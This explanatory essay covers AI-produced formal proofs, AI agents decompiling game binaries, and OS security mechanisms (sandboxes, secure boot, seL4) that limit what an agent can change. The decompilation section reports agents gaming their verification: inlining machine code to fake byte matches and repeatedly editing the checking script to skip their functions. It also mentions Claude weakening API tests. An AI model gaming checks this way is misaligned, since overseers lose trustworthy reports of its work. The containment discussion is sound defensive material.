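In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested how well general-purpose models could write a program together with a proof that it met a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications and used a proof checker to accept or reject each result. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language with a largely automatic prover, on 44% in Verus, a tool for proving things about Rust programs, and on 27% in Lean, where the writer usually has to spell out more of the proof. The tasks differed between the three, so the scores don't directly compare the languages. Most of the tasks were also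 small compared with a payroll system, let alone Bun.

A year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how the company and its partner Theorem, which specialises in formal methods, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. They also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library.

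Nobody needs to read all 180 million lines, provided that the proof checker is reliable and people understand what it checked. A security property is much narrower than full correctness. For example, a program that provably never writes outside its own memory can still calculate the wrong tax. So the 123 results are good evidence that AI can produce many proofs about real software, but they aren't evidence that it could prove a port of one of those libraries equivalent to the original.

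A recent result in mathematics suggests that the length of the proof is no longer the main obstacle. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude, working largely on its own, had written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that this took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean. The theorem itself fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians have agreed on what it means for centuries, whereas the Messages API has no comparably short, agreed statement of what it must do.

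### What a proof leaves open

A proof can't reveal what its specification leaves out, such as the special case in the payroll program. For example, a program meant to sort employees by name could return an empty list and still meet a specification that requires only alphabetical order. That omission is easy to spot in a one-sentence specification but much harder to spot in a 50-page one. If the same agent writes the program, the specification and the proof, it can weaken the specification just as Claude weakened the checks in the API's tests.

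A port may not need a written specification, because the old program can serve as one. Engineers would try to prove that the new program gives the same output as the old one for every input. To do this, they need an exact mathematical description of both programming languages and of every outside component that either program calls. The proof would also require the new program to keep the old one's mistakes, so engineers would have to list any they wanted to fix as exceptions.

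In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Mythos 5 found many more bugs when it was given the rule that the code should obey, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). The researchers took 21 old bugs from four open-source projects, including the database SQLite, and gave the model the source code from before each fix. When they also supplied the rule that the code broke, the model found all 21 bugs by attempting informal proofs of correctness, which are not checked by machine. When it had to work out the rule from the code, it found 8. With ordinary code review, it found 20 bugs when given the rule and 11 when not.

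The sample is small, and several of the newer models Anthropic tested had memorized many of the older bugs during training. But memorization would probably help a model most when it hadn't been given the rule, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one. Models are also getting better at finding the bugs without the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 by code review, while the later Mythos 5.2 found 15.

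*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from another case. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had asked Claude to translate one of the company's software packages into Lean and look for faults, which produced 16 proposed fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. They say that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing what to prove and how to model the program. Both work at Runtime Verification, which sells help with this, so they have an interest in the conclusion, though the results on the 21 bugs support it.

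A proof can also be about something other than the code that runs, as with the proof about sums. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular AI model wrote a particular reply. It exists as a paper, a formal description in Lean, and working code, and the team doesn't promise that all three agree, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The team proved its theorems about the Lean version, but the verifier for everyday use is a faster one in C++. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, which is reassuring but has the same limits as any other test result.

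Trusting a proof also means trusting the program that checks it. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the final check, and it has had bugs. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. The checker is probably the least worrying of the things a proof depends on.

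The compiler and the hardware are harder to deal with. A proof about source code assumes that the compiler translates it faithfully, but a faulty compiler can turn a correct program into an incorrect binary. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this assumption by proving properties of the libraries' compiled code. Such a proof still relies on a description of what each processor instruction does, and the actual chip may behave differently because of a design fault or a failing memory cell. A proof about outputs usually doesn't cover speed. A payroll program could provably calculate every salary correctly but take six weeks to run, which is too slow for a firm that pays its staff every month.

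## Can an AI rewrite software whose source code is missing?

The agents that ported Bun and the Messages API could read the source code. A company that bought its payroll program 20 years ago may have only the binary, and the program's maker may not have the source code either. Game studios, for instance, did not always keep their source code, and Engadget's *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* notes that this greatly delayed the remaster of *Final Fantasy Tactics*. To rewrite such a program, an AI first has to work out what the program does from its machine instructions. In 2026 agents did this for almost all of a large commercial game, but only after the person directing them found an exact way to check their work.

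### What a compiler throws away

A compiler keeps what the processor needs and little else. It drops the comments and usually the names, and it reduces the programmer's data structures to positions in memory. It may also reorganise the program to make it faster, for example by copying a short function into every place that uses it. Many different source programs can produce the same binary, so nobody can be sure of recovering the original source code.

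A decompiler is a program that turns a binary into something resembling source code. Hex-Rays and Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency developed, are two of the best known. A decompiler traces how values move through the machine instructions, looks for the patterns that loops and conditions produce, and outputs rough C.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDecompiler*, use a small function as an example. It makes a list of $n$ numbers that starts at $n$ and goes up in twos. Slightly simplified, and with a descriptive name and a comment to make the losses visible, the source code looks like this:

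```c
// Each row has two more stones than the last
int *make_pile(int n) {
    int *out = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
    out[0] = n;
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        out[i] = out[i - 1] + 2;
    return out;
}
```

A decompiler recovers roughly this from the binary:

```c
_DWORD *func0(int a1) {
    _DWORD *result = malloc(4 * a1);
    *result = a1;
    if (a1 > 1) {
        int v2 = a1 + 2;
        _DWORD *v3 = result + 1;
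        do {
            *v3 = v2;
            v2 += 2;
            ++v3;
        } while (v2 != 3 * a1);
    }
    return result;
}
```

The decompiled code is correct but hard to follow. It no longer mentions stones, and `_DWORD` means only "four bytes of something". The counter `i` is also missing, because the compiler used a quicker way to end the loop. The last number in the list is always $3n - 2$, so the loop can stop when the next one would be $3n$. A reader has to work that out from `3 * a1`.

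A language model can turn this into code that looks as if a person wrote it. In the example, a model's first attempt had sensible names and compiled without errors, but it calculated each number as `(i + 1) * 2 + size`. For $n = 3$ it returned 3, 7, 9 instead of 3, 5, 7. After seeing the wrong output, the model changed `i + 1` to `i`, which fixed it.

### How agents rebuilt a 2009 game

The developer Maurice Heumann ran into the same kind of mistake with a whole game. Over about three months in 2026, with help from a few other enthusiasts, he used agents to rebuild *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009) as C++ source code. He reported on the project on 9 October, according to *3 个月、超 5000 亿词元* from the Chinese site IT之家.

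The agents read the game's binary through the Hex-Rays decompiler and also had the original function names. Playground.ru's *Разработчик декомпилирует оригинальную Call of Duty*, a Russian report from August, says these names came from public databases, an early Xbox 360 version and Mac versions that still contained debugging information.

In the first month, three agents rebuilt functions and a fourth reviewed them. They worked through about 80% of the functions, and the game started, showed its main menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The Tom's Hardware article *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* lists functions that took the wrong inputs, data structures with the wrong layout, and logic that the agents had invented or left out.

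The reviewing agent approved all this. It had no objective standard to apply, and the other agents had filled the code with comments explaining why their changes were right, which seem to have persuaded it. Bun's agents had defended their workarounds in much the same way. Heumann's team eventually deleted every comment, which helped a lot. The team tried to salvage the first month's code, which took longer than starting again would have.

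An automatic check made progress reliable. The team switched to the compiler that had built the original game, and a script compared each rebuilt function with the original byte by byte. The rebuilt game keeps its functions and data at different addresses, so the script checked that each address referred to the right function or data instead of comparing its bytes. Each function either passed or failed, and the script retested functions that had passed in case a later change had broken them.

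The agents immediately tried to cheat by putting machine instructions directly into the C++ code, which can produce the right bytes without recovering any real source code. They also repeatedly tried to edit the script so that it would skip their function. The team banned these shortcuts and made its build system check each time that the script was unchanged.

After almost two more months, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original. Heumann estimates that the agents used 600 to 700 billion tokens, roughly eight times as many as the Bun port used. He puts the cost at $200,000 to $250,000 at public prices, or about €1,200 through flat-rate subscriptions. He says the game runs flawlessly. Outsiders can't confirm his percentages because he is keeping the code private, as it is under copyright.

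### Why cheaper models could do the work

If a function passes the byte check, it behaves exactly as the original did, bugs included, as long as everything it calls and all the data it uses also match. A function that fails may still behave the same. For example, the compiler may have put two independent instructions in a different order, which changes the bytes but not the result.

Some functions may never match. IT之家 attributes the remaining mismatches to output that isn't fully predictable and to the linker, the program that joins compiled pieces into one binary. A linker can alter or merge functions after compilation, and rewriting one function's source code may not reproduce those changes. Heumann believes that the unmatched 16% still behave correctly. He may be right, but he is relying on the kind of judgement that failed in the first month.

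The check also made cheaper, less capable models useful. Without it, two such models, Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's Luna, gave extremely bad results. Late in the project, Luna ran 14 of the 16 main agents, and the stronger Opus 5.5 ran the other two.

The reason is that a wrong attempt does no harm if the script is certain to reject it. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of matching a function on each independent attempt. Its chance of at least one match in $k$ attempts is

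$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $k = 60$, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 95%. A model with this success rate needs 20 attempts on average, while one that succeeds half the time needs two. The weaker model is therefore cheaper overall if each of its attempts costs less than a tenth as much. Without a check, anyone who accepted the weaker model's first attempt would be wrong 95% of the time.

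Real attempts aren't independent, because the comparison shows an agent which bytes differ, and it can use that information in its next try. But for the hardest functions, the chance $p$ that an attempt succeeds may be close to zero however often the model tries. Chris Lewis, who used Claude to decompile the Nintendo 64 game *Snowboard Kids 2*, made rapid progress that faltered once mostly difficult functions were left.

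Stronger models have since gone further. Playground.ru's *Исходный код Resident Evil 4 для GameCube полностью декомпилировали с помощью нейросетей* describes how Aditya Singh used Claude Fable 5.1 to decompile a test version of *Resident Evil 4* in under seven days, using just under 20 billion tokens. The resulting 523,000-plus lines of C and C++ compile to exactly the original bytes. Singh had a file containing the original function names, and his agents rebuilt a 1999 compiler to reproduce those bytes.

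They also needed 782 special markers, some of them empty snippets of machine code, to make the compiler produce the right bytes. The original programmers probably didn't write those. In Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard after AI turns progress into a hollow*, the creator of decomp.dev, a website that tracked such projects, similarly complains that unguided models produce code that matches the binary but wouldn't pass as the original developers' work. Code that matches perfectly can therefore still be difficult to change.

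The byte check also can't verify most changes. Heumann plans versions for Android phones, whose processors use different instructions, so even a perfect port would fail the check. Without such a check, errors can reach players. The developer of IW4L, a separate project, had a model write a new engine for the same game in Rust. Playground.ru's *Энтузиасты представили открытый движок IW4L для Call of Duty* reports that players in early public tests found guided missiles that flew too slowly and a supply crate stuck in mid-air.

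### Code that compiles and code that behaves the same

Researchers usually test decompilation on single functions. *DecompileBench* (2025) compared six conventional decompilers with six methods based on language models, using 23,400 functions from 130 real programs. The models' code was easier to understand, but its functional correctness was 52.2% lower. Later that year, *SK2Decompile* reported that its code behaved correctly in about 70% of cases on one set of short programming exercises and 60% on another.

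*SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison because it tests eight methods on the same 45,000 samples. The samples are 500 C functions compiled for nine kinds of processor at five levels of optimisation, with and without the names. The best method, Agent4Decompile, produced code that compiled and that the test program could call in 64% of cases. The code behaved like the original in 58% and reproduced its bytes in 22%. SK2Decompile came fairly close on the first measure, with 53%, but only 33% of its output behaved correctly. Agent4Decompile receives compiler errors and the results of running its code, which probably explains most of the difference.

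The best systems of 2026 would probably score higher, because Agent4Decompile ran on Gemma 4, a fairly small model, to keep the comparison with other methods fair. But the functions come from a public collection that the models may have seen in training, which could have raised the scores.

Whole programs add a difficulty because the recovered functions have to work together. In *Recompilation Is Not Enough*, Huang, Liu and Chi (2026) had a model repair decompiled versions of 104 GNU Coreutils, the small Linux commands for jobs such as copying files. After a few rounds of correction, 91 compiled and passed their tests, 9 never compiled, and 4 compiled but misbehaved. The `cut` command passed some quick checks but only 2 of its 5 official tests, and two further rounds fixed it.

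The model's success rate would probably be lower than 87.5% on a private program. The researchers did not give the model the Coreutils source code, but that code has been public for decades, and the model may remember parts of it. A private program is also unlikely to come with official tests.

### When part of the system is out of reach

Researchers at the security company Intezer used agents to rebuild the workplace chat app Slack, and the copy worked well enough for them to add a feature that completes users' sentences. But Slack's server runs on Slack's own machines, so the agents had no server binary to study. They built an imitation server from Slack's documentation and the messages the original app exchanged with its server, according to Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026). The agents also copied Finder, the Mac's file manager,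 but that copy still had gaps where the original depends on other parts of macOS.

Some software makers also scramble their binaries on purpose. In April 2026, Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* found that Claude Opus 4.6 could analyze some scrambled binaries, but heavy scrambling made the analysis much slower and more expensive.

Rewritten firmware has to be tested against the device it controls or a simulation of it. Firmware controls hardware by reading and writing special memory addresses, and code that uses the wrong address may still compile and run normally. *EmbedGym* (2026) gives agents simulated processors, circuits and wireless connections to test their firmware against. In its example, an agent that saw only the compiler's output submitted broken firmware immediately because the compiler reported no errors. The fault appeared only when the program had to interact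 with the simulated hardware. To simulate an undocumented device, somebody would first have to know how its hardware behaves. Recovering the old code is also harder for firmware. Agent4Decompile's score for correct behaviour fell to 41% on the instruction set that most small connected devices use.

When source code is missing, an agent can sometimes learn how a system works by experimenting on it. Willison keeps hearing of people who have used agents to work out how to control undocumented devices in their homes, which he says was always possible but rarely worth the effort. He also quotes Rick Brewster, who develops the image editor Paint.NET. Brewster says Claude worked out the formulas behind a set of built-in Windows graphics effects, although he had to supervise its memory management closely. Experiments like these are practical when a wrong guess does no damage, which rules out sending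 trial commands to a hospital's infusion pump.

### Business rules that nobody wrote down

An old payroll system may be easier to experiment on, since an agent can run a copy of it on made-up employee records. *CHISEL-ing Back Source Code with AI-enabled Iterative Recovery* (2026) describes a decompiler, Chisel, that needs no existing tests. It generates inputs by fuzzing, favouring those that reach parts of the old program that earlier inputs missed, and checks the new code against the original binary.

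But old business systems are often written in languages that models recover badly. After one round of compiler feedback, Kohli and colleagues' system recovered working C from 59% of C binaries, but working Fortran from only 11% of Fortran binaries and working Ada, another old language, from 1% of Ada binaries. When asked to produce C instead, it succeeded on 29% of the Fortran binaries and 13% of the Ada binaries. The Fortran and Ada samples were short functions that Claude had translated from C, so these results are a rough guide to real old systems. The study did not include COBOL, which many banks still use.

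Even a perfect recovery would leave out the reasons for the program's rules. Suppose the payroll program adds £40 a month for every employee with the code 9. An agent can find that rule in the binary and copy it exactly. But the binary doesn't record whether the payment began as a union agreement, a legal duty or a favour to an employee who has since retired, so the agent can't tell from the program whether a new system still needs the rule.

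If the old program has stopped running, some of its rules may be lost. Mein-MMO's *Entwickler baut 3 Jahre ein MMO nach, stellt nach über 1.000 Stunden* repeats a claim from Reddit that an AI rebuilt much of the online game *Renewal Online* in a weekend from the files on players' computers. If the claim is true, the AI produced a playable game, but the original servers closed in 2004, so nobody can check its combat rules against any that existed only there.

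### Changing a few instructions

Someone who wants to change one thing about a program may not need its source code. Quesma's *chromatron recompiled*, which describes recovering an entire puzzle game, treats "flipping one assembly instruction" as a much smaller job. Suppose the payroll program refuses any payment above £10,000. To raise the limit, an agent has to find the instruction that makes the comparison and change one number. It doesn't have to know how the program calculates tax, and the rest of the binary keeps working as before. A device that checks signatures would reject even this change, but an ordinary office computer might not.

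An edit like this takes far less understanding than a replacement, but the agent still has to know what else depends on the bytes it changes. In the decompiled list function, it might change `v2 += 2` to `v2 += 3` to make the numbers go up in threes. The loop stops only when `v2` equals `3 * a1`, a test the compiler generated because the numbers went up in twos. For a list of three, `v2` now goes from 5 to 8 to 11 and skips 9, so the loop continues past the end of the list and overwrites whatever is in memory after it. With the source code, a programmer could change the 2 to a 3 and the compiler would generate a new test.

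## What prevents a program from changing a system it can reach?

At the accounting firm, the kernel stops an agent with an ordinary employee's account from changing even one number in the payroll program.

The US Air Force studied this kind of barrier in the early 1970s because it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It was worried about a user who had an account and could run any program he liked, since locked rooms and guarded lines only keep strangers out. An AI agent working from an employee's account is in much the same position. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a defence called the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

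Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, impossible for any program to avoid, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. He argued that without complete analysis, nobody has grounds for certifying the system as secure.

### From a program's request to the kernel's refusal

The list of permissions can take the form of an access matrix, which Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, used to describe most of the protection schemes of his day. Each row is for someone or something that acts, each column is for a thing they might act on, and each cell lists the permitted actions. Part of the accounting firm's matrix might look like this:

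| | Payroll program | Staff handbook | Employee's folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website's account | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Employee's account | read, run | read | read, write |
| Root | read, write, run | read, write | read, write |

Suppose the agent tries to overwrite the payroll program from the employee's account. The agent's program can't write to the disk directly, because ordinary programs run in user mode, where the processor blocks any instruction that controls a device or changes the memory protection. The program has to send the kernel a request by executing a special instruction, which switches the processor to kernel mode and starts the kernel at an entry point the kernel set in advance, so the program can't skip the permission check by starting at a later point.

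The kernel must next identify the program making the request. It uses its own records for this, because a program could give a false identity. Lampson gives the example of a program that the system identifies by the number 6389. If the program sends the message 31, 45, 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45, 9. The system adds the first number, so the sender can't change it.

The kernel then looks up the employee's permissions for the payroll program, which include "read" and "run" but not "write". It returns an error, which Linux displays as "Permission denied", and the disk stays unchanged. The quality of the replacement made no difference because the kernel never examined it.

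All this depends on the matrix being right. If an administrator gives every employee write permission for the payroll program, the kernel will let any of them replace it. Anderson also assumed that the system identifies its users correctly, that people guard the building and the communication lines, and that the hardware works.

The operating systems of 1972 failed his requirements. GCOS III, which ran on Honeywell computers, had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and most of it ran with the memory checks switched off. Mainstream operating systems are now much larger. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts them at tens of millions of lines and cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. Even if programmers now make fewer mistakes than the rule implies, he expects such a system to contain thousands of faults. He counts about ten critical exploits a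 year for Linux.

### Memory protection, sandboxes and virtual machines

A program could ignore file permissions if it could write to the kernel's memory or another program's memory. To prevent this, the processor translates every memory address that a program uses. The kernel keeps a separate translation table for each program, so address 5,000 in the agent's program and address 5,000 in the payroll program normally refer to different places in the memory chips. If the agent's program uses an address that its table doesn't cover, the processor stops the instruction and hands control to the kernel, which usually ends the program. Ordinary programs can't write to the memory that holds these tables.

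Memory protection works only if the kernel fills in the tables correctly and the processor enforces them. Many disks and network cards can write to memory directly, bypassing the processor's checks. Many computers have a second translation unit to restrict these devices, but the kernel has to set that up correctly too.

A sandbox gives a program fewer permissions than the person who started it. An employee might let an agent read and write one project folder but block its access to the employee's other files and the network. This limits the damage from the agent's mistakes and from deliberate misuse. But the kernel that enforces the employee's own permissions usually enforces the sandbox too, so a vulnerability in the kernel can undermine both. The sandbox also doesn't restrict programs that people take out of it. If an administrator copies out a program the agent wrote and runs it as root,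 the program has root's permissions.

A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, with its own operating system. In 1972, Anderson considered virtual machines as an alternative to a single secure operating system shared by everyone. An agent with root access to a virtual machine can rewrite every program there, including the kernel, without changing the real computer underneath. If something goes wrong, the owner can delete the virtual machine and start a new one from a saved copy.

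The hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, has to keep them apart. It can be much smaller than a full operating system, which makes it easier to check, but it can still have vulnerabilities. It also does not restrict access that someone has deliberately provided. If the owner connects a virtual machine to the firm's shared folders so that the agent can work on them, the agent can change the real files.

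### Keeping the credentials somewhere else

A credential, such as a password or a secret key, lets one computer prove to another that it has permission to do something. If the credential is stored on a computer where an agent has root, the agent can probably read it. Many companies therefore keep important keys in a separate device that signs messages on request but has no command for revealing the keys. In 1971, Lampson similarly wanted systems to support programs that a customer could call but not read.

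People can protect passwords from agents in the same way. The agent sends a request without a password, and a program on another computer checks whether the request is allowed. If it is, the program adds the password and passes the request on, so the agent can use the service without seeing the password.

The separate computer still needs rules for which requests to sign. If it signs everything the accounting firm's server sends, someone who takes over the server can't copy the key but can get signatures for as long as they control the server. A limit on each payment would help, and so would requiring the firm's director to approve new account numbers on her own phone. These rules only work if the bank or a computer other than the server enforces them, since an agent with root on the server could remove any rule enforced there.

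### How a device checks its own software

Code signing can stop even an administrator with root from changing a system. The software's maker keeps a private key secret and can give a matching public key to everyone. To sign a program, the maker calculates its fingerprint, a fixed-length number that changes completely if even one bit of the program changes. The maker then uses the private key to calculate a signature from the fingerprint. A device with the public key can verify that the signature matches the program, but it can't produce signatures.

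Secure boot applies this check repeatedly as a device starts. On a phone, the sequence is roughly as follows:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a short program into read-only memory on the processor chip and stores a fingerprint of its public key in the hardware.
2. When the owner turns on the phone, the processor always runs that short program first. The program confirms that the public key has the right fingerprint, then uses the key to check the signature on the next piece of software, the firmware that starts the operating system.
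3. The firmware checks the kernel before starting it.
4. The kernel checks the signature on each application before running it.

If any check fails, the phone does not run the software that failed it. An agent could replace the kernel on the phone's storage with a well-written new one, but the firmware would reject it at the next restart. Changing the firmware wouldn't help, because the program in read-only memory would then reject the firmware.

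On many office computers, secure boot checks signatures only as far as the kernel and the drivers that control the hardware, so the administrator of the accounting firm's server can usually still install an unsigned payroll program. Many PCs also let the owner add keys or turn secure boot off, so whoever can change those settings decides what the machine will run.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved the program, but the program may still have bugs. An old version with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature, so some devices record a minimum version number and reject anything older. Secure boot checks software only as the device loads it, so it doesn't detect an exploit that changes a running program in memory, although restarting the device will bring back the approved version.

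### How long would it take to guess the key?

A 128-bit secret is a string of 128 ones and zeros, so there are $2^{128}$ possibilities, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Suppose a machine could try $10^{18}$ of them a second, roughly the number of arithmetic operations that one of the fastest supercomputers performs. Trying them all would take

$$\frac{3.4 \times 10^{38}}{10^{18}} = 3.4 \times 10^{20} \text{ seconds} \approx 11 \text{ trillion years}$$

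A full search would take the machine about 11 trillion years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. On average, it would find the secret halfway through, after more than 5 trillion years. If an AI wrote a guessing program a million times faster, the full search would still take 11 million years.

Better code doesn't help much with guessing a secret, because a wrong guess reveals almost nothing. The agents that rebuilt *Modern Warfare 2* could see which bytes of a function were wrong and correct them. A properly written check on a secret returns only yes or no, so a guess with one wrong bit gets the same "no" as a guess with 60. Each wrong guess at a 128-bit secret eliminates one of $2^{128}$ possibilities.

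The calculation assumes that a machine chose the secret at random, but people choose secrets that are much easier to guess. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lowercase letters, and the same machine could try all of them in less than a millionth of a second. Short PINs can protect phones only because the hardware limits the number of attempts.

Signing keys differ from random secrets because the public key contains some information about the private one. For common signature schemes of this strength, the best published methods for finding the private key would take an ordinary computer around $2^{128}$ steps. But nobody has proved that there is no faster method, and an AI that was good at mathematics might find one where an AI that was only good at programming could not. A large enough quantum computer would also break the most widely used signature schemes, so companies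 have started to replace them.

Attackers don't need to guess the key if the software that checks signatures is faulty. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found such a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), the model wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker forge certificates, the signed statements that browsers and other programs use to confirm that a website is genuine. A fake site could then have passed as a bank's. The library's developers have since patched the flaw.

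Anthropic found a similar problem in Caliptra, a component that checks a chip's firmware and is the first link in a secure boot sequence. According to Help Net Security, the flaw could have allowed the chip to run firmware that nobody had verified. Anthropic found it during the study *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), in which Claude looked for 21 old bugs and the researchers used the same methods to look for new ones.

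Someone who steals the private key can also get past the signature checks, even if every checking program is perfect. Devices can't distinguish the thief's signatures from the manufacturer's, so they will accept both until someone configures them to stop trusting the key. That may be impossible if the key's fingerprint is permanently fixed in the hardware and the manufacturer provided no spare key.

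### What software can't change

Software has no way to change some parts of a computer. In the strictest kind of read-only memory, the factory sets the contents in the chip's wiring. Neither a program with root access nor the manufacturer can alter them afterward. If the code stored there has a vulnerability, the manufacturer may have to replace the chip to remove it.

A one-time fuse is a component that a chip can change electrically from 0 to 1 but never back. Devices can use a row of fuses to record the minimum software version they will accept. If three fuses have changed, software may be able to change a fourth, but nothing can return the count to two. An attacker who controlled the fuses could still change so many that the device would reject even the newest approved software.

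A one-way network link can send data in only one direction. One common design uses an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. A power station can use it to send temperature readings to an office, and no change to the office computers will let them send a command back along that fibre. But the link doesn't protect the readings once they reach the office.

An agent that can act only through a network cannot reach a machine with no network connection, but few such machines are completely isolated. Someone has to install their updates and collect their results, usually with a memory stick or a laptop, and any other code on that device can get in too. Staff may also add a connection for convenience and forget to report it.

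Other protections are purely mechanical. A valve can release steam at a set pressure even if the control software reports that everything is normal, and a sliding cover can block a laptop's camera. The owner has to check that the part works without software, because some "write-protect" switches only send a signal that software can ignore, and software controls some camera lights.

Even the strictest read-only memory protects only its own contents. A program stored in it may read its settings from an ordinary disk, so someone who can change those settings can change what the machine does without altering the program.

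### Can anyone check that the permissions are safe?

Permissions change constantly as employees create files, share them and leave the firm. Even if each change follows the rules, together they can produce a result nobody intended, such as the website's account gaining permission to write to the payroll program. An administrator would like to know in advance whether any sequence of permitted changes could lead to that result.

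Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every access-control system. Their model consists of an access matrix and a set of commands for changing it. A command may first check that certain permissions are in certain cells. It can then add or delete a permission, or create or destroy a row or column. For example, this command lets a file's owner give someone else permission to read it:

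```
command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
    if own in (owner, file)
    then enter read into (friend, file)
end
```

A permission leaks if some sequence of commands puts it into a cell that didn't already contain it. Leaks are often harmless, since CONFER_read is meant to cause one. Harrison and colleagues suggest excluding the people the owner trusts, then checking whether the permission could still leak.

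Their proof shows that an access matrix can imitate a Turing machine, the simple theoretical computer behind the halting problem. The machine has a tape divided into squares, each with one symbol on it. It looks at one square at a time, and its current state and the symbol there determine what it does next. Suppose the tape reads W, X, Y, Z and the machine is in state $q$, looking at the second square. The matrix has a row and a column for each square:

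| | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | W | own | | |
| $s_2$ | | X, $q$ | own | |
| $s_3$ | | | Y | own |
| $s_4$ | | | | Z, end |

The symbols and the state are represented as "permissions" that a square has over itself. Each square owns the next one, which records their order, and "end" marks the last. Suppose a machine in state $q$ reads an X on square $s_2$ and should replace it with a Y, move left to square $s_1$ and enter state $p$. A command checks for X and $q$ in the cell for $s_2$, replaces both with Y, and adds $p$ to the cell for $s_1$. Other commands carry out the machine's other moves and create a new row and column if it needs more tape.

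The permission that represents the machine's final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always tell whether a permission will leak could therefore tell whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, which would solve the halting problem. Harrison and colleagues add that for at least one set of commands, no algorithm can give the right answer for every starting matrix.

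In more restricted systems, where each command makes only one change, an algorithm can always decide whether a permission will leak. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found and repaired a mistake in the original argument for how hard this case is, and the general result was unaffected. But few real systems are this restricted, since even creating a file and making someone its owner takes two changes.

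Harrison and colleagues showed that an algorithm can also decide the question if nobody can create new users or files, but that doing so probably takes exponential time in general. The matrix then has a limited number of possible states, but with 10 users, 100 files and 3 kinds of permission, there are 3,000 entries that can each be present or absent, giving $2^{3,000}$ states. *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, mentions a different system, presented by Jones, Lipton and Snyder in the same year, that can be checked in time proportional only to its size.

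The theorem doesn't show that every system leaks, and it gives an attacker no way to find a leak. An AI faces the same limit as the administrator, but an attacker needs only one sequence of commands that works and can confirm it by following the steps, while the administrator has to rule out every sequence. Harrison and colleagues expected designers to deal with this by studying individual systems or restricted kinds of system.

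### seL4, a kernel with a proof

The strongest example of this approach is seL4, an operating system kernel that researchers finished proving correct in 2009. It has only about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, because its designers put the file system, network software and device drivers in ordinary programs instead. It therefore comes much closer than Linux to meeting Anderson's requirement that people can analyse the whole mechanism.

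seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains what the researchers established. The kernel's C code does exactly what its specification says and nothing else, and on some processors a further proof covers the binary. The researchers also proved that the specification enforces security between programs, in configurations that support this. A program can't change data without authorisation, interfere with another program's access to resources, or learn another program's information without permission. In such a configuration, an agent confined to one program can't use a mistake in the proven code to rewrite another program, however good it is at finding mistakes.

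The kernel gives each program capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each permit particular actions on one object. A designer still has to assign them correctly. If the designer gives the website's program a capability to write to the payroll program's memory, the kernel will allow those writes, and the proof will still hold.

Users have found no violation of the specification in the proven code in more than 15 years, according to the seL4 Foundation. They have found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs leave out. The Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the unproven parts as about 340 lines written directly in the processor's instructions on Arm chips, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the hardware itself. The proofs also assume that devices that write directly to memory behave properly. The proof that programs can't learn each other's secrets doesn't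 cover information that leaks through timing, such as how long an operation takes.

seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical flaw that could crash the whole system on some older Arm processors, even in configurations with proofs. The flaw involved the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and the proof had assumed that the kernel's cache operations were correct. The same release fixed a flaw that let the software inside and around a virtual machine run its own code in the kernel, but only in configurations without a proof. For the next release, 17.0.0, developers examined more of the code outside the proofs. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits Anthropic with reporting a number of the problems fixed in that release.

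Heiser, who works on seL4 at the University of New South Wales, also notes that its proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, while most modern computers have several. Some electric cars and national security systems already use seL4, but it is hard to build on because it provides so little itself. The accounting firm would need a file system, network software and a payroll program, all of which could have their own vulnerabilities, though the kernel would limit how far a fault in one of them could spread.

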